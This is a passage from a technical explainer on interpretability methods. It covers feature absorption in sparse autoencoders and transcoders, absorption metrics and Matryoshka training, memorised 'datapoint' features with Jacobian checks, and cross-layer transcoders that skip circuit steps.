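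None of the SAEs matched the probes. Feature 6510 had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.81. SAEs with few active features tended to have letter features that were precise but missed many words, while those with many active features had the opposite problem. A missed word isn't necessarily absorption, so the measurement has to find the feature that took over:

1. Find the main features for a letter. Start with the best one, and add another if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
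2. List the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main features are silent.
3. For up to 200 of these tokens per letter, estimate how much removing each active feature would lower the correct letter's logit relative to the average of the others.
4. Count an absorption if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next-largest by at least 1.0.

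The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens the probe classifies correctly. The thresholds are hand-picked, but the "short" feature meets them easily, with an effect above 6, while every other feature has an effect well below 0.5.

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. SAEs with wider dictionaries or a lower L0 had higher rates. The rates varied widely between letters but showed no clear pattern across layers 0 to 17 of Gemma-2-2B. Absorption also appeared in SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B.

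These rates are probably too low, because the method misses partial absorption and cases where several features together take over from the general one. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then attention has already moved information about the letter to the end of the prompt, so removing a feature at the word's position has little effect.

The best evidence that the model uses the absorbed information is still the earlier ablation of the "short" feature. The first-letter direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the feature's decoder vector, so it makes up only 1.4% of that vector's squared length, but it accounted for nearly all of the ablation's effect on the answer.

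### The absorption score in SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, replace the ablation with a calculation that works at every layer. Let $p$ be the probe's direction, $z_i$ a feature's activation and $d_i$ its decoder vector. Each feature contributes $z_i\,(d_i \cdot p)$ to the probe's direction. If $M$ is the total from the main features and $A$ the total from absorbing features, the score for a token is

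$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

For example, if the main feature contributes 2 and other features contribute 6, the score is 0.75. The score is zero if the main features supply all of the probe's direction. Unlike the earlier rate, it includes partial absorption and cases where several features contribute together.

*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) calls this version more consistent and reliable across layers. However, this version shows only what a feature adds to the activation, not whether the model uses it.

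The published settings also set no minimum for a feature's alignment with the probe, so any active feature with a positive contribution counts as absorbing. In a residual stream with 2,304 dimensions, like Gemma-2-2B's, two unrelated directions have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.017. If 80 unrelated features are active at equal strength, their positive contributions add up to about as much as a main feature with a similarity of 0.66 would contribute at that strength. Chance overlap can't explain the overall trend, because it should normally increase with L0, whereas the measured scores fall. But it could still produce a high score for a single word, so a check on one circuit needs a minimum alignment.

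Karvonen and colleagues tested over 200 SAEs of seven designs. When they increased the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, absorption worsened in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. The results for the small model Pythia-160M followed a different pattern, which they attribute to the model's weaker representations of properties such as spelling. A low absorption score in a small model may therefore only mean that there was little to absorb.

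### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE is an SAE whose dictionary contains smaller dictionaries nested inside it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train each of them to reconstruct the activation without help from the features outside it. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features, the main part of the loss is

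$$\sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

Suppose the "starts with S" feature is in an inner dictionary and the "short" feature is only in the outer one. If the general feature is active on "short", the inner dictionary misses only $w$ and has an error of 1. If it is inactive, the error is 2. For partial absorption of degree $\delta$, the inner error is $1 + \delta^2$, and the sparsity penalty falls by $\lambda\delta$, if the penalty is counted once. The loss is lowest at $\delta = \lambda/2$, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the general feature would be 5% weaker on "short" rather than inactive.

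The protection depends on the two features being at different levels. A very common token could have its own feature in the smallest dictionary, and this loss would not prevent that feature from absorbing a general one in the same dictionary.

The same difference appears in a small language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature did not activate on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had both a "Lily" feature and a general female-words feature that still activated on "Lily".

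The table compares Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, both with an L0 of 40.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Reconstruction is only slightly worse, but training with five nested dictionaries takes about 50% longer. Karvonen and colleagues also found that Matryoshka SAEs often lost their advantage on other measures when L0 was above 200.

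A less obvious drawback of Matryoshka SAEs is feature hedging, the subject of *Feature Hedging* (2025). A dictionary that is too narrow to give correlated directions separate features tends to mix them, and the inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow by design. The post *a bunch of matryoshka saes* reports that in toy models hedging and absorption pull the encoder in opposite directions. A general feature may therefore fire on every example it should but still mix in directions specific to its most common examples. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the nested loss also doesn't guarantee that the same useful features recur across training runs or sparsity levels.

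### Absorption in transcoders

The two-feature calculation also applies to transcoders. If an MLP layer writes $s + w$ for "short" and $s$ for every other S word, a transcoder can use one fewer active feature in the same way. Paulo and colleagues used SAEBench to measure how often specific features absorbed letter features in SAEs, transcoders and skip transcoders.

Some transcoders also use Matryoshka training. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs and skip transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* adds that the two smallest models also have cross-layer transcoders and that training used a version of the Matryoshka loss. Google DeepMind (2025) says this technique resolves certain flaws in the first Gemma Scope. But Bussmann and colleagues compared only SAEs, so anyone who builds a circuit from these transcoders should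 still test for absorption.

### What absorption does to a circuit

Suppose a later "say S" feature reads the direction $s$. The invented numbers below follow the proportions of the "short" example.

| Word in the prompt | Active feature | Activation | Fixed part of the link | Contribution to "say S" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sugar | "starts with S" | 4 | 0.60 | 2.4 |
| short | "short" | 20 | 0.12 | 2.4 |

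The later feature receives the same input from both words, but the graphs differ. The path for "sugar" goes through a general step that is missing for "short", where the token feature seems to promote the answer directly. If enough words have features like this, one mechanism looks like a long list of token-specific rules. Chanin and colleagues warn that describing a model's behaviour may then take many more features than expected.

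Reading the weights without a prompt has the opposite problem. The link from "short" has a fixed part of only 0.12, so a reader could easily mistake it for interference.

Ablation can mislead too. Removing the "starts with S" feature on a prompt with "short" changes nothing because the feature is already inactive, but the model may still use the first letter. Chanin and colleagues turned off the feature for a word's first letter and turned on the one for another letter. For the best SAEs in layers 7 to 9, the model's answer often changed to the new letter, but the effect was complete for some words and absent for others. Absorption could explain this difference, although the experiment didn't isolate it.

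The acronym circuit from the previous section has the same ambiguity. Features for "Digital" feed features for saying "D", with no "starts with D" feature in between. Either the model has no such step, or the "Digital" features have absorbed it.

### How to check a token feature

The procedure below adapts the two published measurements to a single circuit. Suppose we suspect that a token feature for "red" has absorbed the property "is a colour".

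1. Collect words that have the property and words that don't, and train a probe on the model's activations. For an SAE, use the activations it reconstructs. For a transcoder, use the output of its MLP layer, because that is where its decoder vectors write. Test the probe on words it hasn't seen, since otherwise it could simply memorise the list.
2. Find the general feature by checking which single feature best predicts the property. Add more features only if they improve the prediction clearly.
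3. List the prompts on which the probe detects the property but the general features are silent or unusually weak.
4. At those positions, calculate each active feature's contribution to the probe's direction, $z_i\,(d_i \cdot p)$. Don't rank features by cosine similarity alone, because a strongly active feature with a similarity of 0.12 can supply the whole property.
5. Zero-ablate the token feature and measure the effect on an answer that depends on the property. Then remove the probe's direction from its decoder vector and repeat the ablation.

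If the effect mostly disappears in the last step, the model is using the general property, and the token feature has absorbed it. If most of the effect remains, the model is using something more specific to "red". If there was little effect to begin with, the task may not need the property, or attention may already have moved it elsewhere. Comparing the result with the result for a colour word that activates the general feature helps distinguish these cases.

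For first letters, the SAEBench code automates the measurement by contribution. It takes about 26 minutes per SAE on an RTX 3090 graphics card, after 33 minutes of setup. Measuring other properties requires a new list of words and a new probe.

When the check finds absorption, we can repair the graph by splitting the token feature's decoder vector into two parts:

$$d = (d \cdot p)\,p + d_{\text{rest}}$$

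Each outgoing edge is linear in the decoder vector, so it splits exactly into a contribution from each part. The first part can be grouped with the general feature across prompts, while the second keeps the label "red". This restores the general step without retraining the dictionary, but the result depends on the probe. If the probe's direction also contains something that merely correlates with colour, the restored step will contain it too.

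### When splitting into token features is harmless

A general feature can also split into specific ones without leaving gaps. In a layer 0 SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with an uppercase "L". Using both instead of one raised the F1 score by about 0.08, and further features added less than 0.01 each. This split is easy to notice and label. A circuit explanation can show the two features separately or group them as "starts with L".

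The same applies to token features if together they cover every case and the explanation groups them. Absorption is worse because the general feature's label suggests that it covers cases it doesn't, and the gaps seem arbitrary. Absorption matters less when an explanation concerns only one prompt. "The 'short' feature promotes S" is correct for that prompt, but it doesn't show that the model has a separate rule for "short".

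Sometimes the model has a separate rule for one token. A model that chooses between "a" and "an" could use a general feature for words that start with a vowel, but "hour" needs "an" despite its first letter. A token feature for "hour" that promotes "an" may represent this exception. A probe for "starts with a vowel" should not detect that property on "hour", so the word would never enter the list in step 3. A probe for "takes *an*" might detect its property there, and the ablation in step 5 would show whether the model uses the same direction for "hour" as for "apple" or a separate one.

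## Checking whether the transcoder memorised a token the model does not treat specially

In absorption, a token feature takes over information that the model uses. A transcoder can also go wrong by learning a special rule for an input that the original MLP handles with its general rules. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) describes this as a failure of mechanistic faithfulness, which requires a transcoder to compute its output by the same mechanism as the MLP it replaces. Just as two sorting programs can return the same list using different algorithms, a transcoder can match an MLP on ordinary text while computing the result differently. The transcoder and the MLP may then disagree on unusual inputs.

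An SAE can be wrong in fewer ways because it describes only what an activation contains. Olah points out that a transcoder must match the MLP's output after a single nonlinear step, which limits how far its mechanism can diverge from the MLP's, but his toy model shows that the two can still diverge.

### A transcoder that memorises one input

The toy model is a single layer that outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs. Two ReLU neurons per input do this exactly:

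$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

In the training data, each input is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly these neurons.

Olah then replaces a fraction of the training examples with one fixed input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The function stays the same and has no special rule for $p$. But if $p$ recurs often enough, the transcoder learns an extra feature, which Olah calls a datapoint feature:

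$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

This feature activates on $p$ and writes $p$. The ordinary features for the first three inputs also stop activating on $p$.

As an invented and exaggerated example, suppose that $\lambda = 1$, $b = 2$, and the ordinary feature for $x_1$ now reads $x_1 - x_2 - x_3$, with the features for $x_2$ and $x_3$ changed in the same way. The table shows the first three values of the input and output.

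| Input | True output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1), the repeated input | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 0.9, 1) | (1, 0.9, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The transcoder is right on the repeated input and on inputs with one positive value, but wrong on the others. If those other inputs are rare in training, its errors on them add little to the training loss.

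Olah says that a transcoder can memorise an input this way only if the input recurs in the training data and training rewards sparsity. On $p$, the faithful solution needs three active features and the memorised one needs one. If each active feature adds $c$ to the sparsity penalty and $p$ makes up a fraction $r$ of the data, memorising $p$ lowers the average penalty by $2rc$. This agrees with Olah's finding that the product of repetition and sparsity pressure determines whether datapoint features form. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, memorisation was marginal.

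To measure memorisation, Olah takes the vector $c_i$ that feature $i$ writes on $p$ and calculates

$$m_i = \text{ReLU}\left(c_i \cdot \hat{p} - \max_{j \le 3}\, c_i \cdot e_j\right)$$

where $\hat{p}$ is $p$ scaled to length 1 and $e_j$ is the direction of input $j$. A datapoint feature that writes $p$ scores $1.73 - 1 = 0.73$. A faithful feature that writes only $e_1$ scores zero, because $0.58 - 1$ is negative. Olah calls the measure crude, and it works only because we know the faithful solution.

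In an attribution graph for $p$, the datapoint feature would have edges from all three inputs and to all three outputs. The graph would therefore contain a path from $x_2$ to $y_1$, although the original function has no such connection.

Zero-ablation would not reveal the mistake, because the datapoint feature supplies the whole output on $p$. Subtracting its contribution has a large effect even though the original layer has no mechanism for $p$. This effect shows that later steps depend on the output, but it doesn't show that the MLP produced the output in the way the feature suggests.

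### Comparing responses to small changes

The faithful and memorised solutions give the same output on $p$, but they respond differently when we change $p$ slightly. The Jacobian is a matrix that records such responses. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in output $i$ per unit of change in input $j$. For the first three inputs at $p$, the two Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{true}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{memorised}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

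Lowering $x_2$ by 0.1 should lower only $y_2$. In the memorised solution, it lowers all three outputs by 0.1.

Comparing weights directly is difficult because many different weights give the same function. For example, we can reorder the neurons in a ReLU layer, or double a neuron's input weights and halve its output weights. The Jacobian stays the same under these changes. It also shows which neurons are active together on a given input.

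Olah's proposed remedy is Jacobian matching, which adds a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss. Computing the full matrices would be very expensive, so he multiplies both by a random vector $v$ and compares the results. On average, this gives the same penalty:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}} \rVert_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\; K\, \lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{TC}}\,v \rVert_2^2$$

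The left-hand side is the sum of squared differences between the entries, and $K$ is a scaling constant. In the toy model, the penalty removed the datapoint feature, but the ordinary features for the first three inputs stayed slightly distorted.

However, a transcoder may be able to match the Jacobian with features that add little to the sparsity penalty. A feature with large weights and a very negative bias can change the Jacobian a lot while barely activating. Olah found that a sparsity penalty closer to L0 helped considerably.

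A perfect match may also be undesirable in a real model. If one feature spans ten neurons that also help represent other features, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one strong response for that feature and nine weak ones that are side effects of superposition. A transcoder shouldn't have to reproduce the weak ones. He calls the note very preliminary and says he has low confidence in its claims.

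Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, compared the Jacobians of transcoders and the MLP in an 18-layer language model. The match appeared to get worse as the transcoders grew. The researchers also report that transcoders broke addition into "lookup table" features for individual calculations, such as 6 + 9 ending in 5. This description is accurate in a sense, but it misses the more general structure that other work suggests models use for arithmetic.

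Neither result shows that the transcoders memorised particular inputs. Each active feature adds a matrix of rank 1 to the Jacobian, so a transcoder with 50 active features can't reproduce more than 50 independent responses, however faithful its features are. As an alternative, Lindsey and colleagues propose replacing each feature with a linear transformation that is active only on some inputs, and one of these activates on full stops. A single-token feature for the full stop would write the same direction every time, while the transformation's output can also depend on the context.

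### From a repeated input to a frequent token

Olah's experiment used a repeated input and involved no tokens, so applying its result to frequent tokens is an inference. No one appears to have published a test for memorised tokens in a language model's transcoder. The inference is plausible because frequent tokens make up most of the training data, and an MLP in an early layer receives similar inputs each time the same token occurs.

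However, the inputs are rarely identical once attention has added context. It is also unclear how common a token would have to be for the transcoder to memorise it. Few tokens make up as much as 5% of a text, the level at which memorisation was marginal in the toy model, but the threshold will differ for a real dictionary with a different penalty and far more features.

The model may also have its own mechanism for the token, since it learned from text with similarly uneven frequencies. Olah notes that models very likely memorise some inputs, in which case a datapoint feature is correct. For example, in *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to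 reproduce 95% of the model's probability for "eat". These included layer 0 neurons that respond to the tokens "for", "something" and "to", so a transcoder feature for "something" could be entirely faithful to this model.

### Transcoder features that match neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* provides the most relevant evidence from larger models. It compares the features of 13 open transcoders with the neurons of the MLPs they imitate. Those MLPs are gated, which means that each neuron multiplies two readings of its input:

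$$a_i = \sigma(W_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}\,x)\;(W_{\text{up}}^{(i)}\,x)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The neuron responds mainly to the direction $W_{\text{up}}^{(i)} + W_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}$ at high positive activations and to $W_{\text{up}}^{(i)} - W_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}$ at strongly negative activations. The paper therefore treats each neuron as two units, each with one input direction and one output direction. It defines a neuron feature as a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding directions of the same neuron.

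The table shows how common neuron features are in the first and second halves of five models, using the threshold of 0.7. The Gemma 2 transcoder is cross-layer.

| Model | Share of dictionary, first half | Share of dictionary, second half | Share of active features, first half | Share of active features, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.6% | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.9% | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
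| Qwen 3 14B | 6.5% | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 23.9% | 21.7% | 43% | 35% |

The share of active features rises from the first half to the second in 11 of the 13 transcoders. It exceeds 50% in the second half in seven of them, so the paper's figure of over 50% in late layers doesn't hold for every model. Attribution graphs show a similar pattern. In lightly pruned graphs for Gemma 3 4B, neuron features make up 25% of the feature nodes in the first third of the model and 60% in the last third.

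Single-token features occur mainly in early layers, where neuron features are less common. But the paper doesn't classify features by the tokens they respond to. We can't equate its non-neuron features with single-token features, because some may respond to something much broader, and some single-token features may match a neuron. Applying the activation test of Cho and colleagues to these transcoders would show how the two categories overlap, but nobody seems to have done this.

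#### Recurrence under another seed

The researchers also trained pairs of TopK transcoders at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random seed. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder in the pair had a feature with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both vectors. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

| Features in the dictionary | Neuron features that recur | Other features that recur |
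|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 94% | 9% |
| 256,000 | 89% | 3% |
| 1 million | 91% | 1% |

Part of the difference comes from how much each group's encoder vectors change during training. In the TopK transcoder that the researchers checked, the encoder vectors of neuron features were nearly perpendicular to their random starting vectors by the end of training. Those of other features had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their starting vectors, so much of their direction came from the random seed.

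JumpReLU transcoders gave a very different result. One with 262,000 features had about 13,000 neuron features and 67,000 recurring features, so at least 80% of the recurring features were not neuron features, and the paper does not explain them. If a JumpReLU feature doesn't match a neuron, that is therefore weak evidence that the feature is arbitrary. This is a large exception, because most of the 13 open transcoders use JumpReLU.

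#### Agreement with the MLP's Jacobian

At the same layer, the Jacobian of a JumpReLU transcoder from Gemma Scope 2 had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron features alone gave the same value, while all the other features together gave only about 0.05. The pattern was similar in other layers.

A feature that combines several neurons can still score well. If several equally active neurons have perpendicular vectors, a feature that combines them in equal parts matches the Jacobian as well as a copy of one of them would. The low total for non-neuron features is therefore evidence that they describe the MLP's local behaviour poorly.

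For the same reason, however, you can't identify a datapoint feature from its score alone. At $p$ in the toy model, the datapoint feature and the faithful feature for $x_1$ each have a cosine similarity of 0.58 with the true Jacobian. The three faithful features together reach 1, while the memorised solution stays at 0.58, so a check for memorisation has to compare the whole transcoder with the MLP.

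#### Removing features used for addition

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* also tests features that Llama-3.1-8B uses for addition. Earlier work traced addition to 28 neurons in layer 18. In one transcoder, 87 features write to the same part of the output, and 63 of them closely match the neurons' decoder vectors. Removing all 87 lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 lowered it to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect.

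The paper describes the 24 as artefacts of incomplete training. But if the three tests are comparable, the drop is 45 percentage points larger when they are removed with the 63 than when the 63 are removed alone. The 24 may supply part of the result when the stronger 63 are missing, so a feature that seems useless on its own isn't necessarily an artefact.

### What transcoders find that neurons miss

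Some transcoder features respond to specific patterns that no neuron singles out. To test this, the researchers chose 1,500 word pairs such as "social security". For each pair, they found the feature in layers 0 to 5 that best detected it, then checked whether the pair appeared in the text that activated that feature most strongly. It did for 75.6% of pairs with a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder, and for none with the neurons of Gemma 3 4B.

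The result depends heavily on the transcoder. On Qwen 3 4B, the share was 21.7% for a Matryoshka TopK transcoder but 2.6% for an ordinary one, though both detected the pairs about equally well. The neurons also contain much of the information. In Gemma 3 4B, probes that used eight neurons instead of one detected the pairs nearly as accurately as with the transcoder.

These features are hard to interpret because a transcoder would have features that match no neuron whether it memorised frequent word pairs or correctly separated pairs that the model represents with several neurons each. The paper says it is unclear how far the original model represents these features. Neurons in Gemma 4 26B, which has many more neurons per layer, passed the same test for 20.1% of pairs, so at least some models have dedicated neurons for word pairs.

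The opening "red" example raises the same question. The prompt asks Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word "красное", and the model predicts "red". Three neurons in layer 22 are active on the Russian word, but none responds only to red things. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to various colours and the word "color", and the third to similar-sounding tokens such as "red", "ted" and "teddy".

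One of the TopK transcoder's features for the token "red" nearly copies the third neuron. Two others combine neurons, mainly the first two. Four neurons together reproduce the decoder vectors of these two features with cosine similarities of 0.85 and 0.78, compared with 0.73 and 0.58 for the best single neuron. Among the texts that strongly activate the first neuron, these two features pick out a group about "red", while other features pick out groups about transparency and visibility. By contrast, the Gemma Scope 2 transcoder has a feature for the first neuron that, like the neuron, mixes "red" and "transparent".

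The two mixed features look like single-token features, but they are active on a prompt that doesn't contain "red". They may represent the colour in more than one language, with English examples at the top of the list because the text is mostly English. This makes it less likely that the transcoder simply memorised the English token, but doesn't rule it out, because by layer 22 the MLP's inputs for "red" and "красное" may be similar enough to activate the same memorised rule.

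Transcoders reconstruct the MLP's output better than a small set of its most active neurons does. However, after a short training run fits a linear correction to the neurons' output, the neurons preserve the whole model's predictions better than the transcoders do. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs therefore seems to have little effect on predictions.

Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on layer 2 of their sparse model, where the true units are known, each with as many features as the layer has neurons. On average, the transcoder feature closest to a neuron's write vector had a cosine similarity of 0.709 with it, compared with 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder did better, but 0.709 still corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Its normalised reconstruction error was only 1%, so a transcoder can be very accurate without recovering the model's units.

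### How to check a token feature

Suppose a circuit contains a transcoder feature that seems to respond only to "red", and we want to know whether the MLP responds specially to that token.

#### Does the feature recur?

One check is to train a second transcoder on the same data with a different seed, then look for a feature whose encoder and decoder vectors each have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the original feature. If there is no match, the explanation may depend on the random seed. A TopK transcoder for one layer of Gemma 3 4B takes about three hours to train on a single H200 graphics card.

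If the feature recurs in both runs, it may still be a datapoint feature. Both runs use the same repeated data and sparsity penalty, which can lead both transcoders to memorise the token. A match with a neuron is stronger evidence that the model treats the token specially, but only if the encoder vectors weren't initialised at neuron directions. When the researchers initialised them that way, the share with a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron rose from 11% to 92%.

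#### Does the transcoder match the local Jacobian?

1. Choose positions where the feature is active on "red", and record the MLP's input at each.
2. Choose some small changes to that input, such as steps towards the inputs for "blue" and "crimson", steps towards "red" in another context, and random directions.
3. Apply each change and compare how the outputs of the MLP and the whole transcoder respond.
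4. Repeat at words of similar meaning and frequency that have no feature of their own.

If the responses match much worse on "red" than on the other words, the transcoder may have memorised it. If they match poorly on all the words, the transcoder is a poor local model of the MLP, and the test shows little about "red". Larger steps are also worth trying, because superposition can blur the response to very small ones.

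#### Does the MLP treat the token differently from similar ones?

We can first look for an MLP neuron that responds to "red" and to no other colour word. Such a neuron is good evidence that the model treats the token specially, but the model may do so even without one, because several neurons can single out a token together.

A more direct test is to leave every occurrence of "red" out of the transcoder's training data and measure its error on "red". In Olah's toy model, a transcoder trained without $p$ learns the faithful features, so it should also be accurate on $p$. For comparison, we can leave out "blue" and "green" in separate runs and measure the error on each. If the transcoder predicts the MLP's output on "red" about as well without training on the token as with it, the MLP probably doesn't need a special rule for "red". If the error rises much more for "red" than for the other colours,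 the MLP does something with "red" that its responses to other words don't predict. This test doesn't require the feature to match a neuron, so it also suits early layers. Nobody seems to have tried it on a language model.

If these checks suggest memorisation, the feature's outgoing edges may still be useful for the prompt, since they describe an output that the MLP produces on "red". The incoming edges are less trustworthy because they describe how the transcoder recognises the token. To see how the MLP produces that output, we can replace the feature with the MLP's most active neurons at that position and trace their inputs.

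## Checking whether a direct path from token to output skips steps

A circuit may have an edge directly from an early token feature to a "say X" feature or to the answer's logit. The model may have such a direct association, but if the graph comes from a cross-layer transcoder, the transcoder may instead have collapsed several of the model's steps into one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) demonstrates this in a toy model and argues that the usual training loss encourages it. Like datapoint features, skipped steps are a failure of mechanistic faithfulness, but they can occur even when no input recurs unusually often.

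### Merging layers and skipping steps

Cross-layer transcoders merge some steps by design. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the per-layer transcoder graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" has a path of length 7 made up entirely of "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. With a cross-layer transcoder, features in layer 1 replace the whole chain. In a pair of graphs for an analogy between capitals, the average path length from prompt to answer was 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

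The cross-layer graph is shorter and easier to read, and it omits little if the layers only strengthen one signal. But in the per-layer graph, the "Copenhagen" features also activate a "Denmark" feature, and the "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features then reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the interaction also occurs in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to that model.

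Lange and colleagues distinguish cross-layer superposition from multi-step circuits. In cross-layer superposition, several layers independently add to the same feature. In a multi-step circuit, a later layer reads what an earlier layer computed and turns it into something else. If the two layers write in largely perpendicular directions, the circuit has more than one step. A cross-layer transcoder can represent both cases in the same way, as an early feature that writes to several layers.

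### A two-step circuit that becomes a lookup table

The toy model has two MLP layers and no attention. Its four inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are each +1 or −1, and it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Lange and colleagues set the weights by hand, so the true circuit is known. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

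The second layer has one neuron, which reads their outputs:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), $e$ and $g$ are 1, so $i$ is 1. For (1, −1, 1, 1), only $e$ is 1, so $i$ is 0. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream.

Lange and colleagues trained a JumpReLU cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Eight first-layer features did all the work:

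| Features | What they detect | Effect on $e$ to $h$ | Effect on $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | One each of the four input combinations that make the expression true | Set the values | Raise it |
| Four | That one of the two XORs is false | Cancel the values for that XOR | Lower it |

One feature is active when the expression is true, and two or three are active when it is false. The features in the first row also activate on some inputs that make the expression false, but the negative contributions from the second row cancel their effect on $i$. The transcoder has therefore replaced a two-step circuit with a lookup from inputs to outputs. Its graph would show $i$ coming directly from $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, although the original model can produce $i$ only through the second-layer neuron.

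The per-layer transcoders also reconstructed everything perfectly, but their second-layer features read only $e$ to $h$ and activated only when the expression was true. Their first-layer features can't write to the second layer's output, so some second-layer feature had to produce $i$. But per-layer training doesn't guarantee the right circuit, because that feature could still have read $a$ to $d$, which remain in the residual stream.

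A simplified version of the lookup shows why one step is enough:

$$\begin{aligned} i = {} & \text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3) + \text{ReLU}(a-b+d-c-3) \\ & + \text{ReLU}(b-a+c-d-3) + \text{ReLU}(b-a+d-c-3) \end{aligned}$$

Each term is active for one of the four combinations that make the expression true. A reader of the original post suggested making the toy model more convincing by finding inputs other than +1 and −1 on which the transcoder and the model disagree. This simplified lookup gives the same $i$ as the original whenever all four inputs are between −1 and 1, but the two can differ outside that range. For (1.5, −1.5, 1, 1), the original gives 1 and the lookup gives 0.

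An intervention distinguishes the original model from the lookup much more easily. If we remove $e$ to $h$ from what the second layer reads, $i$ falls to 0 in the original model on every input, while the lookup's answer doesn't change.

### Why writing to another layer costs so little

A cross-layer transcoder needs some early features to reconstruct the early layers. Once such a feature is active, it can also write to later layers, so the transcoder may not have to activate another feature there. A TopK transcoder limits only the number of active features, so the extra decoder vector doesn't count toward the limit.

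The JumpReLU transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues do penalise decoder vectors, but not by much. Their sparsity penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\left(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, z_i^{\ell}\right)$$

where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is all of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one long vector, and $c$ is a constant. If these vectors have lengths $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the length of the joined vector is $\sqrt{r_1^2 + \dots + r_n^2}$. Writing equally strongly to four layers instead of one therefore only doubles the length. Lange and colleagues propose adding the lengths separately, as $r_1 + \dots + r_n$, which would make it four times as large. They consider this the most promising fix to try first, though they had not trained a transcoder with it.

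The table below compares the sparsity penalty for two ways to write a vector of length 0.5 to a later layer: adding another decoder vector to a feature that already writes a vector of length 1, or activating a new feature in the later layer. All activations are 1, $\lambda$ is 1, and $c$ is 2 where the penalty uses a tanh.

| Penalty | Extra decoder vector | New feature |
|---|---|---|
| Joined length | 0.12 | 0.50 |
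| Separate lengths | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| tanh of joined length | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| tanh of separate lengths, added first | 0.03 | 0.76 |

Using separate lengths removes the advantage when the penalty has no tanh. With the tanh, the penalty for a strongly active feature is already close to its maximum, so adding to its decoder vectors barely increases the penalty, whether or not the lengths are separate.

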